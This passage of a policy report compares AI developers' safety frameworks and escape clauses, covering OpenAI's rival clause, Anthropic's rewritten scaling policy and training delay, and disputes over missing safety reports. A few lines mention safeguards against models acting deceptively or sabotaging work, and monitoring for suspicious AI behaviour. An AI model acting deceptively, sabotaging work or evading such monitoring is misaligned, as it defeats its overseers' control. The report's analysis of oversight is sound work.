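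The procedure is stricter if marginal risk, meaning the danger Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already create, plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the report. If Anthropic also considers the industry-wide risk high, the report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

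This is the closest any of these frameworks comes to making the office that uses an exception get someone else's agreement to renew it, which seemed to keep exceptions rare in other fields. Anthropic has to justify its released models again in each new report, so it would need repeated approval to keep relying on marginal risk. However, the Trust is part of the company's own governance and is much less independent than the foreign governments that reviewed US requests for methyl bromide.

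The company could also avoid the Trust's veto in two ways. First, the policy does not specify who decides whether marginal risk played a "major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means. An executive could therefore avoid the veto by presenting the same decision as resting mainly on low absolute risk. Second, the company could amend the policy to remove the veto. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which cannot veto them.

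Anthropic must publish an amended policy on or before the day it takes effect and list the changes. Outsiders can compare the versions, but may get no notice before the new one applies. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI added its clause in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the latest known. If another developer builds or releases a system that reaches High or Critical capability in some area without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, subject to four conditions.

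OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. Confirming it is fairly easy if the rival has published its model for anyone to download, because OpenAI can test it. It is much harder if the rival uses the model only internally or has safeguards that outsiders cannot inspect. The framework does not specify how OpenAI should confirm the facts, and it does not require anyone outside the company to check them.

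OpenAI must also conclude that lowering its safeguards would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. This depends heavily on how its model compares with others, because two models can both count as High in cybersecurity even if one is far better at finding software flaws. Removing safeguards from the better one could add a lot of risk. The framework doesn't define "meaningfully", so OpenAI would decide whether an increase qualifies.

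The third condition is that OpenAI publicly acknowledge the adjustment. A secret waiver would therefore breach the framework, whereas the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons allowed secret waivers until Congress intervened. But the clause sets no deadline or minimum level of detail for the acknowledgement, so OpenAI could comply with a sentence in a technical document published on the day of the release.

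Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. This partly solves the problem with marginal risk. Suppose an attacker needs only one unprotected model, and two companies have each released one. Either company can truthfully say that protecting its own model would achieve little, although protecting both would stop the attacker. If both companies had OpenAI's clause, they could not both rely on it, because each would have to be more protective than the other. Anthropic's rules on marginal risk have no such requirement.

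The fourth condition is only as strict as the rival's safeguards, though. If the rival has none, almost any protection meets it, and any restraint has to come from OpenAI's own assessment of the overall risk. The clause also has no end date, and OpenAI does not promise to restore its safeguards if the rival later fixes or withdraws its model.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause also covers High models, and it applies even if the rival has developed a system without releasing it. OpenAI would still need safeguards, and they would have to be stronger than the rival's.

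#### Who decides at OpenAI

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. The board's safety committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

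OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision, but this is a weaker check than Anthropic's approval requirement because the decision stands if the board does nothing. At Anthropic, a report that relies heavily on marginal risk remains unapproved if the board or Trust does nothing.

Changes to the framework go through the same process. The advisory group reviews a proposed amendment, the chief executive decides, and the board can intervene. The framework requires a review at least once a year but sets no notice period for changes.

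#### Whether later documents keep the clause

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. This framework has no clause about rivals, but it did not replace the older *Preparedness Framework*, which does have one. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

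The newer document may still limit use of the older framework's rival clause. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it does not list a rival's conduct as a reason to accept more risk. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so it could take a rival's model into account anyway. Material changes to the newer document go to the board's safety committee, and OpenAI must publish them with its reasons within 30 days. That deadline does not apply to adjustments under the rival clause.

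In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level, which it did for cybersecurity. In the rewrite, OpenAI could loosen the rival clause or tighten it, for example by adding a deadline or an end date.

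### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind gave itself a broader exception in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would do society little good if only one company used them, and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. It could therefore decline to adopt them if other companies generally had not, without having to show that a particular rival had released a dangerous model. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a third version of the framework that September, with more areas of risk and a revised assessment process.

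Meta built the comparison with rivals into the threshold itself. In its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, a model reached the most serious level if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had listed. If a competitor's freely available model already enabled the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own did not do so uniquely, and it would then have no need to invoke or announce an exception.

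OpenAI avoided this problem for biological and chemical weapons by measuring how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of AI. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's release cannot move a model back below the High threshold, though it can affect the safeguards OpenAI requires.

### How the two main exits compare

| | OpenAI's rival clause | Anthropic's marginal-risk procedure |
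|---|---|---|
| Trigger standard | A rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the small extra risk its models add |
| Who decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with approval from the board and the Trust |
| Who is consulted | Safety Advisory Group, though leaders can act without it | Internal reviewers and usually outside experts |
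| What the company publishes | An acknowledgement and supporting information, with no deadline | A Risk Report every three to six months, with redactions |
| When the exit ends | No end date | No end date, but each new report must justify the models again |
| Who can amend the framework | Chief executive, after advice; the board can reverse | Board, after consulting the Trust |

### Exits that need no clause

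A company can often reach the same result without using any of these clauses, because it interprets the rest of the framework too.

OpenAI's main standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, argues that this phrase would suit any level of danger and does not specify how much assurance is enough. It also calls the biological threshold unclear, since a model might help one novice in ten thousand or all of them. The critique is more favourable to the rival clause. It argues that a promise to acknowledge weaker safeguards publicly is better than no promise, and that having the clause might make OpenAI readier to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. This is close to the economists' case for a costly exit, though the critic doubts that the framework constrains OpenAI much.

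The same vague standard lets OpenAI respond to a rival less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's dangerous release could therefore lower what the group regards as sufficient in an ordinary review, without OpenAI having to invoke the rival clause or meet its four conditions. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might include the comparison, but it can summarise or redact what it publishes.

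The framework also has a soft exit for Critical models. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so the length of the halt depends largely on how demanding the company chooses to be. Leaving the details until then may be sensible, because nobody could have written detailed safeguards for these models years in advance.

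#### Deciding that a model is below the threshold

Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those crossing its threshold for automating AI research. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattack ability, so the ability that led OpenAI to designate Astra as Critical would not trigger these promises by itself.

A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of automation, so that two years of progress happen in one. If models normally became nine times more powerful in a year, measured by computing power and efficiency together, they would become about 81 times more powerful in a year at the doubled speed.

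Anthropic makes this judgement itself, and the result can be hard to interpret. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two documents from November 2026. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. In a filing the next day, it said that the company had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about the company's direction. The second statement may matter more for the promises to delay, because the first of those promises also covers a company that will "imminently" develop a highly capable model.

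Outsiders may disagree with a developer about when its models crossed a threshold. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, almost four months before the filing, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Developers sometimes resolve doubt cautiously, and OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out.

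#### Models and users outside the rules

The *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but systems used only inside the company mainly if they are a substantial advance. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. The framework covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that might help someone kill 500 people would fall below that threshold, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* would cover it because its threshold is 50 deaths or $1 billion.

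Anthropic uses software to screen requests and answers as part of its protections against biological and chemical misuse, but its policy allows exemptions for trusted users. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need answers that the software would block. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish how many users are exempt.

### A worked example: a rival releases an unprotected model

Suppose a rival releases a model that anyone can download, that has no safeguards, and that can help a novice make a known biological weapon. Suppose also that OpenAI and Anthropic each have a model with the same ability, but screen its use with software that irritates customers by blocking some harmless questions.

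OpenAI could test the rival's model and confirm the danger within days. Its advisory group would then assess whether weaker screening would meaningfully increase the overall risk. Someone determined to build a weapon could already use the rival's model, which suggests a small increase, but OpenAI's product might be easier to use and reach many more people. If the chief executive decided to go ahead, OpenAI would have to say so publicly, keep some protection and provide evidence that this protection was stronger than the rival's. An outsider would see the announcement and could test the product, but might not see the risk assessment. If OpenAI instead treated the weaker screening as "sufficient" in an ordinary review, it might not announce the change.

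Anthropic would have less freedom to weaken its protections against this kind of misuse. It lists them among the plans it expects to carry out regardless of its rivals, and says it will keep them at least as strong over time. The rival's release gives it no stated reason to do otherwise. It could still amend the policy, but outsiders would see the new version and a list of changes. It could also depart from the protections described in its last Risk Report, but it would have to report any noteworthy departure, usually in the next Risk Report.

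The result is different if the rival's unprotected model can automate AI research. Anthropic would have a similar model but no clear lead, and at least one competitor would lack strong safeguards, so neither promise to delay would apply. Anthropic could continue, but if it justified this mainly by marginal risk, it would need approval from the board and the Trust.

Outsiders might have to wait about seven months to learn why if the decision comes just after a Risk Report's cutoff date. Each report covers the company's models up to a date as much as 30 days before publication, and the next regular report may follow six months later. Anthropic must publish sooner if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed. It can redact the public version but must disclose each redaction.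 If the redactions prevent readers from judging the risk, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version, and Anthropic will ask for public comments within 30 days.

OpenAI might not need an escape clause in this second case. Its framework rates a model Critical if AI progress runs at about five times its 2024 speed for several months, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace. A model that tripled the pace could therefore be over Anthropic's threshold but only High under OpenAI's framework, unless it met OpenAI's other test for Critical by outperforming human research scientists. For a High model in this area, OpenAI's framework requires protection against theft but no safeguards against misuse. OpenAI could release the model with that protection in place and would have no adjustment to announce.

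## Have AI developers used their escape clauses, or rewritten the commitments instead?

No AI developer has publicly invoked a clause that excuses it from a commitment because of a rival's conduct or an emergency. When a safety commitment became burdensome, developers usually changed its wording or argued that it did not cover the case. Anthropic narrowed a security requirement in May 2025, eight days before releasing the first model subject to that requirement, and removed its promise to pause in February 2026. Developers have also kept some burdensome commitments, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

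### The record since October 2024

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic widens its escape clause | Amendment |
| March–April 2025 | Google publishes safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after the model | Missed duty (disputed) |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a safety report | Reinterpretation |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic narrows a security requirement | Amendment |
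| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic switches on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Commitment kept |
| February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that a watchdog says its framework required | Missed duty or reinterpretation (disputed) |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic removes its promise to pause | Amendment |
| August 2026 | Anthropic publishes a risk report that, according to METR, understates how much its research has sped up | Missed duty (disputed) |
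| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic states that it has met its AI-research threshold | Commitment kept, with few automatic consequences |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic announces a training delay, a pause in general releases and a 14-day wait | Commitments added |

Anthropic accounts for seven of the ten events, but it also publishes detailed promises and lists its changes to them, so outsiders can see when it changes one. A developer that makes few precise promises leaves few events to record, so the count doesn't show that Anthropic is the least reliable developer.

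None of the ten is a waiver. Anthropic could have used its escape clause until February 2026, and OpenAI has had one since April 2025. Both clauses called for some public acknowledgement, so the lack of any acknowledgement is better evidence of non-use than the Pentagon's silence about its weapons review. It is still weak evidence of restraint, because developers would want to escape the safeguards only once they became burdensome, and that has happened only a few times.

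Amending the policy was also easier for Anthropic than invoking its escape clause. Anthropic needed its own board's approval for an amendment and could present the new version as an improvement. Invoking the clause would have required it to point to a rival without equivalent safeguards, acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The Pentagon amended its limit on cluster munitions partly because the limit allowed no waiver, whereas Anthropic amended its policy even though it had a waiver available.

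### A security rule narrowed days before it applied

Anthropic's earlier policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The third level, ASL-3, required measures against misuse of the model for chemical and biological weapons and against theft of its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

A new version of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025. It no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who had, or could request, lasting access to systems that process the weights. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

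There is a reasonable case for the narrower rule, because people who need access to the weights for their work are among the hardest thieves to stop, but the timing is harder to defend. Anthropic had no need to change the old wording that week if it could already meet it, and otherwise the old wording would have required it to hold Opus 4 back. The amendment meant that Anthropic never had to disclose whether it could meet the old wording, and outsiders don't know.

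Anthropic put the rest of ASL-3 into effect as promised, even though it was not certain that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It says the policy led it to build better classifiers, the software that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy. These are the company's own claims, but users can see the classifiers at work, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to avoid them because they block some harmless requests. This is the clearest case so far of a developer carrying out a conditional commitment against its commercial interest when the condition arose.

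### Why Anthropic removed its promise to pause

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would stop developing and releasing models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The third version of the policy dropped that language. Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem, in which a careful company that stops alone falls behind careless ones.

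One was that the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened its case.

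Another reason was that one company might be unable to achieve the highest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes RAND's top standard for protecting weights, Security Level 5, as "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new policy also moved Security Level 4, a lower standard meant to stop theft by state-level attackers, into its recommendations for the whole industry. RAND's judgement of Level 5 does not support that part of the change, because it does not show that Level 4 was unachievable.

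Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy. This counts in its favour, since a quiet redefinition would have been much harder for outsiders to notice.

#### Was the promise ever unconditional?

Holden Karnofsky, who led development of the new version at Anthropic, argued that revision had always been part of the plan. He regarded the original policy as a first attempt at a new kind of risk management and expected it to change fundamentally. In earlier writing on conditional commitments, he had suggested escape clauses and relied on such commitments eventually becoming regulation. By 2026 he thought sufficient regulation unlikely, so he no longer expected the original approach to work.

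Critics replied that they had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards while keeping the promise. Some recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as binding and mentioning future revisions, but not saying that it depended on what rivals did. Others said that people had chosen careers partly because of the policy. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. The critics' more basic objection, which does not depend on those conversations, is that if the company can rewrite the condition whenever a pause looks unwise, its leaders' opinion at the time decides whether it pauses.

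Karnofsky is right about the policy's text. Anthropic had said from the start that it would update the policy, and the escape clause made every safeguard conditional in principle. But the clause was in a footnote, while the main text presented the policy as a public commitment. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it. Karnofsky himself called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" the biggest change in the new version.

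#### A mixed verdict from outside

Williams and Freund wrote their assessment for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, though they speak only for themselves. Their first reaction was "rather negative", but they became more positive as they studied the policy. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little danger even when they added a lot. It could also drop the promise and explain why, which they thought was the best option.

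That list leaves out a fourth option, a promise that Anthropic could still escape, but only with difficulty. For example, it could have committed to announcing amendments months in advance, or given an outside body a vote on them. Lohmann's work on monetary policy suggests that a commitment can keep much of its value if escaping it is possible but difficult. Williams and Freund do recommend some less demanding additions, such as minimum staffing for safety work and board approval before the release of models above a certain capability.

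They still saw a loss. Under the old promise to pause, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn more scrutiny, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A report in which Anthropic admitted high risk but justified the release would not have the same effect. They also worried that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks might use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. But they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, so they believed the deleted promise had been worth less than it seemed.

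In exchange, Anthropic introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as "hard commitments". It kept its existing safeguards.

Under its old policy, Anthropic had to hold back a model that crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, unless it invoked its escape clause. Under the new policy, it can go ahead with such a model if any close competitor lacks strong safeguards, provided it keeps its existing protections and explains its decision. The amendment therefore removed the restriction for some of the cases the old rule was meant to prevent, though no such case had publicly arisen by then.

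### Missing and late safety reports

Developers have also avoided commitments by arguing that a model fell outside them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, the report that normally describes a model's safety tests. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so there would be no separate card. OpenAI's head of safety systems later said that the model was no more intelligent than the company's o3 and offered no new ways of interacting with it. In May OpenAI published some of its safety test results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page.

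Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on what "frontier" means. In July 2023, OpenAI and other developers promised the White House that they would publish safety reports for significant new models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time. GPT-4.1 needed a report if the frontier is fixed at July 2023, because the model was more capable than GPT-4, but not if the frontier moves with each new release. OpenAI chose the second reading, which lets a company release a series of capable models without reporting on them as long as a better one is already available.

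Google's lapse is harder to explain in this way, because Gemini 2.5 Pro topped several rankings when it appeared on 25 March 2025. Google published a short model card 22 days later, on 16 April. In the meantime it told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. But the public could use the model during those three weeks, so people faced whatever risks it posed without that documentation.

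In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it and other companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The commitments called for transparency but set no deadline for a model card, so Google could publish late and still claim to comply. The delay more clearly broke the 2023 promise to report on new public releases, unless an experimental release doesn't count as public.

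A more serious allegation came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law, which by then required developers in California to follow their own published frameworks. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and interpreted it as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

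OpenAI kept its commitment if its reading had always been the intended one, but if it settled on that reading only when the model was ready, it reinterpreted the rule to fit. The framework's text doesn't show which happened, and OpenAI both interpreted the wording and assessed the model itself. It could have removed much of the doubt by clarifying the passage before it had a model that depended on that reading.

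### The AI-research threshold as a test case

Anthropic met its threshold for automating AI research soon after rewriting the consequences of meeting it. The 2025 policy had two thresholds in this area. A model would cross the first if it could fully do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the second if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. According to Williams and Freund, the February 2026 version kept only one threshold, close to the second, at which AI would compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

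The baseline later changed as well. Zinner reports that the policy now compares Anthropic's pace of progress with the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. This may have raised the threshold, because Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its faster progress in 2025, and that progress could now count towards the baseline.

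#### What the August report left out

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration.

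The public statement was not false, because 1.97 is less than two. But a reader would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was safely below its threshold, when the company privately thought it plausible that it had passed the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In Anthropic's favour, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not crossed the threshold by July.

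METR published a separate study the same day, based on 11 weeks of work that included reviewing internal performance data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

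That range is 60 times as wide as the gap between 1.97 and 2. The two figures come from different analyses, but the comparison shows how little a precise threshold constrains a company when the measurement is so rough. An honest evaluator could place Anthropic on either side of the line. Others would also struggle to check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern about research on speeding up AI research, but the redactions leave the public relying on two organisations' conclusions.

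#### How Anthropic declared the threshold met

Anthropic announced its decision in the documents for its stock market listing. In the first, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It made the declaration on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

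Under the policy, this led to more monitoring and research. Anthropic had planned to keep central records of its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It had also planned ambitious security research and more systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. Its internal testers were to find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug-bounty programmes combined. Anthropic committed to pursue these goals, but it did not commit to reaching them by the time it met the threshold.

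The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to pause. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its rivals' position and safeguards, and its call for a strong argument that the risk is contained is only a recommendation for the whole industry. The 2025 policy would have required more of a company whose models had reached this level, including security against state-level attackers and an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The comparison is imperfect because the older thresholds measured what a model could do, while the November declaration rests partly on forecasts.

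One argument for the rewrite was that heavy consequences gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring a threshold met. The events of November are consistent with that, since the company made the declaration once it carried few automatic consequences, and based it on expectations rather than proof from a finished model. But a company selling shares to the public also has to disclose important risks, and METR had just published its doubts, so Anthropic may have had little choice. It also gained less credit for candour than it would have if the admission had heavier consequences.

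### The delay of November 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The company's first filing to list its shares, a month later, suggested that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as supporting outside evaluators but leaving other measures to industry-wide action, and as describing AI that improves AI as central to the business.

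Anthropic went further on 30 November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced several voluntary steps but repeated that a full pause would be "infeasible and undesirable".

- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model follows human intentions and values.
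- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that screen for misuse, which had fallen short of the standard it thought more capable models needed.
- Whenever it trains a model more capable than any before it, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making later models more capable.

Reports at the time often did not distinguish the training delay, which affects a model that does not yet exist, from the release pause, which affects models Anthropic has already built. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

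Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the training delay. He attributed it to a higher standard that the company had recently set itself. His reason, that security and alignment were not yet good enough for the next model, is close to what would have required a pause under the old policy. But this time Anthropic chose the standard and the length of the delay at the time. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

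#### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be half its lead. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 95% less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

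Amodei compared the delay with the distance between competitors, while the forecasters asked how much later the world would reach dangerous AI. Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff can keep improving their methods during the delay and apply them when training begins. If the forecasters are right that so little progress is lost, the delay may also shorten Anthropic's lead by less than six weeks. The delay could still be useful if the security work succeeds, because a thief can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist.

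The 14-day wait could matter more, because it applies again with each new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept observing the wait while AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and full automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. Researchers lose little during each wait because they can continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

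Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic adopted. He had argued in his September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and on these estimates even the longer wait would fall well short of that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. But Lifland called the wait "non-negligible" and useful practice for a longer one.

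#### Whether the delay was costly

One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. Neither had evidence about Anthropic's schedule. Outsiders can see that the company has not released a model, but not easily when it would otherwise have started training one.

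Some of the other changes look expensive. Amodei said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Rumours that Anthropic had found new ways to break encryption were circulating at the same time, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. If investors did welcome the delay, safety commitments may cost developers less than they suggest when they explain why they cannot act alone.

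Pressure on Anthropic from the other side had been growing. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had said that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. These critics had little formal power over the company, but they belonged to a community that had once been among its closest allies. They may have been the kind of small audience with enough expertise to tell a good excuse from a bad one.

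Anthropic also has ways out of the new steps. It decides whether a model advances the frontier and so whether the 14-day wait applies. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as experimental, and Amodei wrote only that he hoped to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. Until it does, Anthropic can end the wait without a waiver or a policy amendment.

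## What happened when the US government asked AI companies to drop their limits on use?

OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demand to use their models for any lawful purpose, though OpenAI's contract adds some limits. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Trump administration then tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and military contractors. A court in San Francisco struck down most of those measures in August 2026, but a court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion from military contracts in September.

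### Rules on use, and how companies loosened them

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a company's models. It is separate from the company's safety framework, so it could forbid a customer from using a model to design a missile even if the model met every requirement of that framework.

Three large developers changed their rules on military use between January 2024 and February 2025.

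| Company | Date | Old rule | New rule | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024 | No use for "military and warfare" | No use to "develop or use weapons" | Amendment |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | The same limits for every customer | "Carefully selected government agencies" may use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence | Waiver in effect |
| Google | February 2025 | No weapons or other technology meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | Work in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | Amendment |

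OpenAI's old ban could have ruled out work the company wanted to do, such as cybersecurity research with a Pentagon agency. Google made its pledge in 2018, after employees protested against a military project that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. When Google dropped the pledge, its executives argued that democracies should lead in developing AI.

Anthropic's change worked like a waiver because Anthropic chose which agencies qualified, and the general policy still applied to everyone else. In 2024 the company kept its bans on weapons design and malicious cyber operations even for the chosen agencies. But by January 2026 its policy for the Defense Department allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company had still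 never allowed lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

No government had publicly demanded these changes, and the most likely motive was business. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that in 2025 all three companies and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to build AI prototypes for the US military. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements were each worth up to $200 million over two years.

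Anthropic had few ways to enforce the limits it kept. With ordinary customers, it can train Claude to refuse harmful requests, and it can run software that detects and sometimes blocks banned uses. On the military version, the monitoring software can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the software's results or the military's requests. The two limits were promises in a contract, and Anthropic probably would not have known if the Pentagon had broken them.

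### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage limits before Claude could join GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier by instructing his staff to put an "any lawful use" term in all contracts for AI services.

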